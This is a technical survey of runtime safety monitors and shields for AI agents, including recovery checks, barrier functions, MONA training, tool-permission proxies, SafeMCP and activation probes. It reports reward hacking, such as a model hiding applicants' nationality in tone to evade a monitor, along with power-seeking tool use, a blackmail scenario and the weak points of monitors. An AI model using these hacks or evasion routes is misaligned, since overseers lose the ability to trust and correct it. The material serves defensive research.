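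Risk budgets have a similar problem when the estimates are too cautious. If a world model assigns a 0.1% risk to every harmless step, a 1% budget runs out after about ten steps. The shield then has to restrict the agent to the actions with the lowest estimated risk, which may not be enough to finish the task. A larger budget would let the agent continue the task, but would also let a harmful run continue for longer.

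A monitor with a sensitive running score could limit the disruption from false alarms by having each alarm trigger a deep check instead of stopping the agent. If 40% of long harmless runs set off an alarm and the deep check wrongly confirms 5% of those alarms, the monitor stops only 2% of the harmless runs. The deep check has to use different evidence from the score, since a second model that makes the same mistakes would confirm most of the false alarms.

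An automatic response can also cause harm itself. Stopping an agent halfway through a database migration may leave the data unusable. Urbina and colleagues describe earlier work in which a plant's controller ignored its sensors after an alarm and relied on predictions instead. The researchers concentrated on making sure that this response to a false alarm could never put the plant in an unsafe state.

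## Monitors that keep a safe way out at every step

If engineers have proved that an emergency response is safe, a monitor can check before each action whether that response would still work afterwards, and block the action if it would not.

These monitors rely on a backup policy, a simple, verified way of acting that brings the system into an invariant set of safe states, which it never leaves while the backup policy is in control. A state is recoverable if the backup policy can reach the invariant set from it within N steps without passing through an unsafe state. The monitor allows an action only if it leads to a recoverable state. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action for that step.

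### Why better planning does not help the agent

If the system starts in a recoverable state, every state it visits is recoverable, and therefore safe. This follows by induction, because if the current state is recoverable, the next one must be too.

Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the agent's action passes the check, the next state is recoverable, because that is what the check tests. If the action fails, the system takes the backup policy's action instead. The backup policy's path from a recoverable state runs through safe states to the invariant set, so the next state is either further along that path or already in the set, and is therefore recoverable too. The same argument applies at every later step.

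This proof assumes nothing about the agent except that it makes proposals, each of which passes or fails. The result therefore holds for an agent that acts at random and for one that plans a thousand steps ahead and knows exactly how the monitor works. An agent that plans better can find better routes through the recoverable states, but no sequence of proposals leads out of them.

An ordinary lookahead monitor accepts any path that stays safe for H steps, wherever it ends. A recovery check also requires the path to end where the system can stay safe forever, so it rejects paths that lead to dead ends. If the forecast is too short, a lookahead monitor misses harm, whereas a recovery check blocks actions that it could have allowed. Goodall (2026) notes in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* that the choice of N, the recovery check's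 forecast length, affects only the computing time and how restrictive the shield is, not the safety proof.

### The braking car again

For the car approaching the cliff, the backup policy is full braking, and the invariant set is every state in which the car is standing still, short of the edge, with the brakes on. A car at speed v with braking rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so the monitor allows an action only if at least that much distance is left afterwards. With a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, the limits are as follows.

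| Distance to the edge after the action | Highest speed allowed |
| --- | --- |
| 40 m | 20 m/s |
| 22.5 m | 15 m/s |
| 10 m | 10 m/s |
| 2.5 m | 5 m/s |

When the car has 45 metres left, this monitor blocks it from driving another second at full speed, which would be fatal. If the car brakes fully for that second instead, it has 27.5 metres left and is moving at 15 metres a second. It needs 22.5 metres to stop from that speed, so it can still stop in time.

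If the monitor simulates only two seconds of braking, it never lets the car exceed 10 metres a second, even on an empty road, because a faster car would still be moving when the simulation ended. By contrast, a two-second lookahead approved 20 metres a second with a wall 35 metres away.

The rule also blocks some safe actions. If there is a side road before the cliff, a driver might be able to turn into it from 25 metres away. The monitor does not count this as a way out, because its backup policy brakes but doesn't steer. A more capable backup policy makes more states recoverable, but is harder to verify.

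### Shields computed from a full model

Classical shields use a backward calculation to find every safe way out in advance. Alshiekh and colleagues set up this calculation as a game between the agent and an abstraction, a coarse model of everything the environment might do. The calculation finds the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. Within the model, this is the largest possible invariant set. The shield allows every action that is certain to lead to a state in the winning region.

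One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when a valve is open, and flows out at up to 1 litre a second. The valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. With 95 litres in the tank, a monitor that looked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve, since the level could reach only 97. But the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and the level could reach 101. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also makes sure the valve opens when the level falls too low, because a closed valve has to stay closed for three seconds, while up to 3 litres drain away.

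The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. Shields for two grid worlds and a simulated car took two seconds or less. The car never crashed with its shield, while an unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action carries a risk of harm that no later choice could remove.

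A shield needs a model of the environment, and that model can become very large. Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so 40 facts can produce about a trillion. The guarantee also ends if the environment does something that the model rules out. The algorithm counts that as a win for the agent, because no shield can guard against behaviour outside its model. From then on, the shield allows everything. A designer who wants more protection could treat such an event as an alarm and hand control to a person.

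### Simulating the backup policy during the run

Model predictive shielding tests only the states that the agent is about to enter, so it doesn't have to compute the whole winning region. It needs a simulator, a backup policy and a way to recognise that the system has come to rest safely. It simulates each action the agent proposes, followed by up to N steps of the backup policy. This takes at most N + 1 simulated steps, however many actions are available, because the backup policy picks one action in each state, whereas the Atari shield's worst-case search grows exponentially with the horizon.

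This method has the full guarantee of the induction proof, but it can stop the agent from doing its job. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on a simulated robot whose goal lay behind two rotating walls, each with a small opening. Whenever the robot tried to pass through the first opening, the shield took over and pushed it back. By the end of training, most runs had not got past the first wall.

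The dynamic version searches five steps ahead for a recovery that also makes progress towards the goal. The search considers only recoverable states, and if it finds nothing, the ordinary backup policy takes over. A poor search can therefore reduce the agent's reward but cannot make the agent unsafe, so a five-step horizon is enough here.

In eight tests with moving obstacles, the dynamic shield intervened an average of about 21 times per episode, compared with about 90 for the ordinary one. (The paper's text gives 24.7 and 124.1, which do not match its table of results.) On one version of the task with two rotating walls, the average reward rose from −0.9 to 13.0. Three methods that discouraged violations only through training averaged up to 12 violations per episode in these tests, and none earned a positive average reward.

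Planning each recovery took about 0.4 seconds. A car at 20 metres a second covers 8 metres in that time, so the recoverability check would have to account for the delay. The method also requires a perfect, deterministic simulator.

### Control barrier functions

For machines that move continuously, a monitor can sometimes replace the simulation with a formula. A control barrier function, h, gives each state a safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) set out the theory, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses it in this form:

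rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive constant. In *CBF-RL*, for example, the robot's speed limit is α times its distance from an obstacle. The closer the system gets to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it has to approach. A margin that starts at h₀ is still at least h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it never becomes negative and the system never leaves the safe set.

At each moment, a filter searches the actions that satisfy the inequality for the one closest to the agent's proposal. This search is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

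For the car, the distance d to the cliff does not work as a margin. Braking changes the speed at once but the distance only later, so the rate of change of d does not depend on the action. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that in such cases a filter cannot enforce the inequality even if the machine has unlimited power. The designer can instead use the distance left over after an emergency stop:

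h = d − v²/2a

If the car brakes at rate b, this margin changes at a rate of −v(1 − b/a), and the inequality becomes

b ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

With α at 1 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the filter requires no braking at 60 metres, at least 2.5 metres per second squared at 50 metres, and the full 5 at 40 metres. Braking therefore starts early and gently. Full braking always satisfies the inequality because it keeps h constant, so it serves as the backup policy in the proof.

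Other systems may have states in which no available action satisfies the inequality. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) derives conditions under which such an action always exists. In one of its simulations, the filter kept runs from six starting states out of a forbidden region, while an unfiltered run from one of those states entered it.

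A filter that keeps a machine safe can still prevent it from reaching its target. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies controllers that would always bring the machine to its target without a filter. With a filter, the machine may stop somewhere else, loop forever or drift away without limit.

### Plans that end in an invariant set

Model predictive control offers the same protection if every plan has to end in an invariant set. After the controller carries out the first step of such a plan, the remaining steps still lead to the set, and the controller can add one more step that keeps the system there. This gives it a valid plan for the next round, even if it finds nothing better. The controller needs a model, a description of the invariant set and enough time to solve an optimisation problem at every step. But because it can choose any route to the set, it can allow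 actions from which a fixed backup policy would not recover.

Describing the invariant set is usually the hardest part. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) reviews shields that plan a route back to a known safe region, and notes that all need a representation of the safe states. Goodall explains that the computation required by the standard method for general systems grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million cells for three variables and a trillion for six. Faster methods exist for simple backup policies, such as linear controllers, but they may find a smaller set than necessary.

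Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) turn an invariant set directly into a barrier function in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*. A filter that uses only the set typically does nothing until the system reaches the set's edge, but theirs has a setting for how early it intervenes. They also trained a faster approximation for machines with little time to compute, but the safety guarantee applies only to the exact version.

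### Learning the model

While the agent trains, Goodall's shield learns how the system behaves. It uses Gaussian processes, which predict the next state and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. The designer must still supply a linear backup policy and its invariant set. At step t, the shield allows an action only if the backup policy would then succeed with probability at least 1 − ε_t. If the values of ε_t add up to ε, the total risk over the run is at most ε. For example, if a total risk of 1% is divided equally in advance among 1,000 steps, each step can carry a risk of 0.001%.

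Confirming such a small risk with 95% confidence by sampling would take about 300,000 simulated recoveries without a failure. The Gaussian process lets the shield calculate the uncertainty directly instead. Goodall reports no violations in the simulated control tasks, but the guarantee applies only once the learned model is well calibrated.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, learn the backup policy as well. They train it to minimise the probability of ever reaching harm, counting late harm as heavily as early harm. Their method has three modes, and the guarantee weakens when the designer knows less.

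| Mode | Source of the risk estimates | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | Safe from the start of training |
| Model-based | Probabilities estimated from data, checked over a limited horizon | Statistical |
| Model-free | A safety critic learned from experience | Depends on the critic converging to the right values |

### Safety critics and what they miss

Goodall and Belardinelli's 2023 shield for Atari games simulates 15 steps and uses safety critics to estimate the harm after that, which extends the check to 30 steps. A violation carries a penalty of C, multiplied by a factor γ for every step before it happens. Any violation within 30 steps therefore adds a penalty of at least γ²⁹C, and the shield counts a simulated path as safe if its total penalty is lower than that.

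This shield reduced violations by 21% to 97% in single training runs on five games. In *Kung Fu Master*, violations fell from 427,476 to 10,936 over ten million steps. In the racing game *Enduro*, they fell from 167,933 to 132,147, which was still more than two other types of agent had without a shield.

The induction proof doesn't cover this design, because the design's backup policy is also a trained network. When the shield blocks an action, nothing guarantees that the replacement action leads to safety.

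The critic can also miss dangers, because it learns that a state is dangerous from violations that follow it in the game or in the world model. It can rate the conveyor belt in the earlier example as dangerous only after some real or simulated robots have ridden it into the acid. If a kind of harm is too rare or too late to appear in training, nothing teaches the critic to predict it. The harms the shield misses then depend on the training data, rather than on a known lookahead distance.

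Even a perfect critic can miss serious risks, because it estimates an average. Suppose γ is 0.99, so a path counts as safe if its cost is below about 0.75C. If the path ends in a state with a 50% chance of immediate disaster, the critic correctly estimates a cost of about 0.5C, and the path passes. All 512 sampled paths could pass this way.

The shield allows for estimation errors by raising the required share of safe paths from 90% to 99%, which blocks some acceptable actions. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) also consider a lenient threshold, here 81%, which avoids blocking acceptable actions but could allow a true risk of 28%. They chose the strict threshold, but it gives no protection in states where the error is larger than the designer assumed.

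### What the proof takes for granted

The induction proof relies on four assumptions about the monitor and its surroundings. If one fails, the agent's intelligence matters again, because a capable agent is more likely to find and exploit the failure.

The monitor's model has to be correct. If ice reduces the car's braking rate from 5 to 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance from 20 metres a second grows from 40 metres to 100. A monitor that still assumes a rate of 5 would approve states from which the car goes over the edge. Designers usually address this by planning for the worst case within stated limits. If they assume a braking rate of only 4, the monitor requires 50 metres, which is enough on any road where the car can brake at least that hard. Wabersich and colleagues guarantee safety for disturbances up to a known size. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*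 (2026) treats the uncertain parts of the model as an adversary and requires that there always be a way to continue that obeys the shield, whatever the adversary does next. These margins do not help on a road that is worse than the designer's worst case, and wider margins block more useful actions.

The monitor also has to track the system's state. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built monitors called shields for agents that see only part of their surroundings. A shield keeps a list of all the states the system could be in, given what the agent has seen and done. It allows an action only if every possible result leaves a list of states for which a single strategy can keep the agent safe, whichever of those states is the real one. For example, switching on a light is normally harmless but could cause an explosion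 if there is a gas leak, so such a shield would forbid it as long as a leak remains possible. The agent can often get permission by looking first. In one test, an agent that has to evade a robot can scan the area to rule out some of the robot's possible positions.

Across six small environments, unshielded agents violated the safety rules in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while shielded agents never did. When the researchers switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes, violations occurred in an average of 1,867 episodes, compared with 27 when they phased it out gradually. To build the shield, the designer needs a model that includes every event that can happen, because one omission can invalidate the guarantee. The designer doesn't need to know how likely each event is.

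Information can also arrive late. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) computes shields that remain safe when their observations are several steps old. In one test, a robot collects treasures in a grid while a child chases it, and the shield has to prevent collisions. A three-step delay reduced the treasures collected in 2,000 steps from 50.1 to 30.2 and increased the shield's interventions from 117 to 182. With the delay, the shield has to keep the robot further from the child's last observed position, which leaves the robot less room to move.

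Keeping a fixed distance from harm is not enough. Cano Córdoba proves that, for any delay, there are systems in which the agent can be any number of steps from harm and still have no safe strategy. The agent needs to act differently in two situations, but the delay makes them look the same until it is too late.

The labels of harm also have to be complete. Some harms depend on the order of events, such as publishing a file after copying confidential data into it. *RECREG* can handle these by adding an automaton that tracks progress through a forbidden sequence. The automaton's position becomes part of the state, so a shield can block the step that would make the rest of the sequence unavoidable. But the designer still has to specify the sequence. If the labels omit a harm, the invariant set may contain it, and the backup policy could then lead the system to it.

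Finally, the monitor must check every action through which the agent can affect the system. The proof applies to the car only if the driving program has no connection to the accelerator that bypasses the monitor. A language-model agent may also affect the system through programs it started earlier that are still running, or through other agents or people who act on its messages. The designer can either have the monitor check these effects as actions or include them in the model of what the environment might do.

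### Why invariant sets are hard to define on open computer systems

A stationary car with its brakes on stays where it is. The nearest equivalent for a language-model agent is to stop and wait for a person, but a computer system keeps changing while the agent waits. If the agent has made a confidential file public, strangers can keep downloading it. Stopping can also cause harm, for example by leaving a database migration half finished. So stopping is a safe backup policy only in some situations, and the monitor has to identify which ones.

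Some actions also can't be undone. A backup policy can withdraw a sharing link but can't make someone forget what they have read. A payment may be reversible only if the recipient agrees. A worst-case model has to include the possibility that the recipient refuses, so it would treat every payment to an outsider as irreversible. If the model covered everything that outside people and machines might do, very few states would count as recoverable. A narrower model would omit events that could break the guarantee.

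Nobody can list the states of such a system either, because they include file contents, permissions on many accounts and the behaviour of services that other organisations run and update. A learned world model can forecast some of this, but it would have to predict correctly whether the backup policy would succeed from every state the monitor approves. If a prediction is wrong, the backup policy may fail, as it may on an unexpectedly icy road.

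Smaller parts of a computer system can have a usable invariant set. Many databases let a program group its changes into a transaction, which the database can cancel as a whole until the program commits it. Cancelling is then the backup policy, and the database with its original contents is the safe state. The monitor can protect those contents while allowing the agent to make any edits inside the transaction, without forecasting their effects. Cancelling does not protect information the agent has read, and it is no longer possible once the agent commits the changes. Before the commit, the monitor must establish that the new contents are safe or that a verified way to restore the old ones will still exist.

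## Defences that do not depend on forecasting outcomes

A recovery check has to predict whether the backup policy would succeed, and nobody can guarantee that prediction on an open computer system. Some defences rely less on forecasts. Developers can train the agent without giving it extra reward for long schemes, remove the actions such schemes need, or examine the agent's internal state for signs of what it is about to do.

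### Training without credit for later outcomes

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that come after it. If a route through a monitor's blind spot ends in a high reward, training therefore reinforces the harmless-looking steps at its start. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which removes the credit for later rewards.

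At step t, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward for the current step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r_t + A_t

The new term, A_t, is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer, a person or a language model, makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can still learn long tasks, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can recognise in advance.

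The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to earn a high reward through a strategy its designer would reject. One test environment is a small grid game with two boxes, where the agent should push only one into a hole. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and every other move subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and score twice.

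Suppose the honest route takes 5 moves and the hack takes 15. With γ = 1, the honest route earns 0.96 in total and the hack earns 1.87, so ordinary training favours the hack. In this game, MONA's approval is the reward that an honest agent would go on to earn from the next position, which excludes any reward for the second box. The first honest move scores −0.01 + 0.97 = 0.96. If the first move of the hack leaves an honest agent six moves from finishing, it scores −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94, so MONA favours the honest move.

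*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports how often neural networks trained on this game hacked it, using data that Farquhar and colleagues released. After ordinary training, the networks hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. After MONA training, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

### Tests with language models

Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks with two steps each. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first step.

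In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, even if they covered very little. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them, so it scored well in training but badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training and higher on the separate tests. The setup was somewhat artificial because the researchers had to tell the model to program badly so that training had something to improve.

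In the loan task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A second language model served as the monitor and penalised any mention of nationality in that text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

In a post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the model made nearly perfect decisions after ordinary training, which is possible only by using nationality. The monitor hardly ever objected. The model had learned to convey nationality through its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When trained with MONA, it scored about 70%, the best possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application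 made no difference to its decisions.

Penalties from the monitor may not have caused the hidden signals. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post by the same team, describes a run in which the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality and got almost the same results. They suspect that earlier safety training had made open mentions of nationality so rare that the hidden signal was easier to learn. Developers therefore cannot assume that an agent's reasoning will stay readable just because they never trained it against a monitor.

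### What MONA gives up

MONA stops an agent from learning strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, including good ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant, which an overseer would probably not have approved. They prove that MONA can still improve on an expert if approval equals the expected reward from letting that expert take over after the action. But they did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, in which developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking.

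Designers might try to recover the lost performance by basing approval on real or simulated outcomes, but this can bring the hacking back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the final decision of a frozen copy of the model. The model in training learned to send signals that the frozen copy acted on. Basing approval on very accurate forecasts of reward, such as those from a good world model, could cause the same problem. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a good loan decision and so rate the rewritten application highly.

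Heath tested approval from a simple model trained to distinguish intended behaviour from hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what the designer intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

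### Plans that training did not reward

MONA addresses harm that falls beyond the horizon or is spread over small steps, but only where the agent would have learned to cause it for reward. Nobody has to label the harm or recognise the scheme, because the first step of the scheme earns no extra reward unless the overseer sees merit in it. Accidents are still possible, and so are harmful actions that bring reward in a single step. For example, in the programming task, an agent could write code that lists the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and that it cannot cause unacceptable harm by itself.

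Under MONA, an agent gains no extra reward from a long scheme, even if it knows about the method. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, training gives the agent an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. The incentive to influence approval is a weakness, because an agent that knows its overseer well may be able to make a bad step look good.

The proof also concerns only what training rewards, and an agent's goals may differ from its reward. A language model can learn to plan from the human writing in its training data. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that an agent might reason about its own future while working on a task and choose a step that commits it to a plan. They credit this concern largely to an essay by the researcher Richard Ngo. The two language-model tasks can't resolve it, because the models had no private space to work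 out such a plan. In the camera game, MONA removed hacking from an agent that had already learned it, but removing a habit in a small game is much easier than removing a goal that shapes behaviour everywhere.

### How one irreversible action lengthens the horizon

If an agent cannot take an action, the monitor does not have to predict that action's consequences. Suppose an agent manages customer records. It can move records to the trash, restore them, or empty the trash. Emptying the trash starts an unstoppable process that deletes the three remaining copies, one per step. The designer has labelled the states "published" and "no copies left" as unsafe.

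| State | Possible next states |
| --- | --- |
| Records in place | In place, in the trash, published (unsafe) |
| Records in the trash | In the trash, in place, three copies left |
| Three copies left | Two copies left |
| Two copies left | One copy left |
| One copy left | No copies left (unsafe) |

The three states after the agent empties the trash are dead ends. A monitor with a three-step forecast allows the agent to empty it, because one copy still exists when the forecast ends, so the monitor needs a four-step forecast to block the action. If the designer removes the connection from "in the trash" to "three copies left", the agent can no longer reach a dead end. The only remaining harm is publication, which happens immediately, so a one-step forecast is enough to block it.

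The designer could instead keep the connection but require a person to approve its use. If 2 of an agent's 500 actions are irreversible, a person can examine those two far more carefully than they could examine all 500. The person's forecast then replaces the monitor's where a mistake would be permanent. The person still needs evidence that doesn't come only from the agent, and must be willing to refuse.

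A delay before deletion becomes final also helps. If deleted records stay in the trash for 30 days, the monitor doesn't have to predict a mistake, because the records can be restored if someone notices it within that time. Publication can't be undone this way.

Fixed limits work against every source of blindness, including harm that nobody thought to label, but only for the actions they remove. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an open environment usually offers many ways to achieve the same result. For example, an agent that cannot delete a file might still be able to overwrite its contents. An agent that knows about the limits has a reason to look for other ways to get the same result, so permissions should cover effects, such as changing a file, as well as named tools.

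### Enforcing limits outside the agent

Instructions alone do not reliably stop an agent from using forbidden tools. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested three language models on 200 adversarial tasks designed to make them use such tools. When the only protection was an instruction, the models made unauthorised calls at rates of 4% to 37%. The paper proposes a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that hides the forbidden ones and refuses any call to them. The proxy reduced the rate to zero and added less than 2 milliseconds to each request.

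The enforcement also has to be beyond the agent's control. *Governed MCP* (2026) warns that some safety libraries run inside the same process as the agent's own software, where one line of code can switch them off. If the limit is properly separate, the agent cannot make the forbidden call even if it knows every detail of how the limit works.

### How SafeMCP restricts tools

A fixed list of permissions may be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the list at every step. Its system runs on a server that supplies tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The paper defines an agent's power in a state as the set of actions available there.

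When the agent requests a tool, SafeMCP predicts the next state and classifies it as safe, critical or unsafe. A state is safe if no available action could lead to catastrophic failure, critical if at least one could, and unsafe if the failure has happened or become unavoidable. SafeMCP blocks a call that would lead to an unsafe state. Otherwise, it allows the call and hides any tools that it predicts would cause irreversible harm if used in the new state.

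In one example, an agent gains access to an administrator account and could disable the firewall to keep its connection open. SafeMCP removes the tool for disabling the firewall, so the agent instead configures the specific ports it needs. The agent can continue without first proposing the dangerous action and having it rejected.

Wang and colleagues tested SafeMCP on PowerSeeking Bench, a set of 112 tasks they wrote to tempt agents into acquiring too much access, and on ToolEmu, which has 144 tasks with unintended risks. In the table, safety is the share of cases in which no unsafe action got through, and utility is the share in which the agent did the expected work.

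| Benchmark and agent | Safety without SafeMCP | Safety with SafeMCP | Utility without SafeMCP | Utility with SafeMCP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PowerSeeking Bench, GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 92% | 17% | 35% |
| PowerSeeking Bench, Gemini Flash | 57% | 97% | 12% | 29% |
| PowerSeeking Bench, Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 88% | 13% | 19% |
| ToolEmu, GPT-4o | 42% | 99% | 25% | 22% |
| ToolEmu, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 94% | 54% | 42% |
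| ToolEmu, Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 85% | 7% | 7% |

SafeMCP improved safety in every case. On PowerSeeking Bench it also helped the agents do more of the expected work, while on ToolEmu utility stayed the same or fell. One competing guard, Qwen3Guard, reached 100% safety on PowerSeeking Bench, but the agents it guarded completed at most 7% of the expected work. SafeMCP also cut the cost of the ToolEmu runs from $2.42 to $1.50, because the agents made 382 calls to their language model instead of 584. All these agents use older models, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

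SafeMCP depends on a forecast, unlike a fixed limit. When Wang and colleagues left out the training stage that teaches it to predict what tools do, safety on ToolEmu with GPT-4o-mini fell from 98% to 80%. The training data used tools from ToolEmu, though not the test cases themselves. On Agent-SafetyBench, which SafeMCP had not trained on, its average safety score was 77.6%, compared with 31.2% for an undefended agent.

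SafeMCP's two layers can correct each other to some extent. In one run, the system did not detect that a search for a guest had returned an ambiguous result, so it left the email tool available, but it then blocked the email that would have sent private access records to the wrong person. Both layers rely on the same model, though, so both may miss a kind of harm that the model cannot detect. Wang and colleagues did not test an agent that knew about SafeMCP and searched for its errors. A designer could limit the damage by using SafeMCP only to tighten a fixed list of permissions.

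### Reading the agent before it acts

Nationality determined the decisions in the loan task, but the model's text contained almost nothing for the monitor to flag. Researchers have therefore tried probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A typical probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

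Probes can recognise harmful text well. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks. But to act in time, a monitor must detect a harmful action before the agent produces it. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (2026), Fomin, David and LeVi tested three methods for this, each on a different model, and none was a reliable monitor.

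The researchers looked for an internal direction in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that separates a fine-tuned version of the model from the original. The direction they found separated the two perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But when used as an alarm, it flagged none of the 143 contexts taken from just before the model's turn, and none of the 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course that the researchers had started for it. If those 342 cases were independent, the true detection rate would very probably be below 1%.

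Fomin and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's state at the end of an unsafe opening that they had written for it. The probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached an AUC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always giving the more common answer. When they trained a probe on one subject area and tested it on another, it gave no improvement over that baseline in five of six combinations.

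One study of Gemma-3-27B used directions that represent emotions, in a scenario where the model could use a tool for blackmail. The directions had sensible meanings, and adding them to the model's activations changed its behaviour. But directions for unrelated concepts, such as cats and the weather, also had effects, which weakens the case that the emotions specifically drove the blackmail. The study also compared two runs that began with the same text and diverged later. The model's internal states were indistinguishable until the inputs first differed.

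That last result limits every probe of this kind. A network that receives the same input computes the same activations, apart from small numerical differences. If the agent's choice depends on a web page it has not yet opened, its current activations cannot contain that choice. If the choice depends partly on the random sampling of the model's words, a probe can at best estimate the probability of each option.

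### Better results from complete runs

The strongest positive result comes from a different task. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) pass the record of a complete run through a separate language model and train a probe on that model's activations. Their system, TACIT, therefore uses another model's internal representation of what the agent did, not the agent's own state before it acts.

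One study compared pairs of runs with identical messages and actions. Only the description of the tool that the agent used differed, which made the action safe in one run and unsafe in the other. The verdicts of three existing guard models were no better than chance on these pairs. Yet a simple score computed from the same models' activations was higher for the unsafe run in up to 94% of pairs. Editing the description of a tool that the agent never used had almost no effect on this score, so it was not merely responding to missing text.

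Across six benchmarks, TACIT's best version had an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs) of 86.2, compared with 62.3 for the best existing guard. When Jiao and Anderson excluded each benchmark from training before testing on it, the gap narrowed, with scores of 65.7 and 61.1. Much of TACIT's advantage therefore depends on training on similar runs, as did the Llama probes' ability to predict behaviour.

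Other work gives some reason to expect better probes for the moment before an action. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) finds that probes on a network's middle layers can detect mistaken tool calls, including types of mistake absent from training. But detecting a mistake is different from detecting an intention to cause harm. *PRISM* (2026) trains probes on the state just before a model starts its response, and finds that unsafe tool calls are most predictable at a layer past the middle of the network in the three models it studies.

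A good pre-action probe would address one cause of forecasting errors, the monitor's uncertainty about what the agent will do next. It might also reveal a plan whose harm lies beyond the horizon, if the agent has already formed that plan. It would not help with accidents, because an agent that doesn't foresee the harm has no harmful intention to detect. It also would not show how other people and programs will react.

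Probes are less certain than fixed permissions to work on an agent that knows about them. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports that 14 open-weight models could change their internal states to some extent when told to, but that current models could not use this to evade a probe for deception. Training could change that, because Shah and colleagues' worry about using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal also applies to probe scores. Developers who want to keep a probe as a monitor should therefore leave its score out of the reward and retest the probe after any further training.
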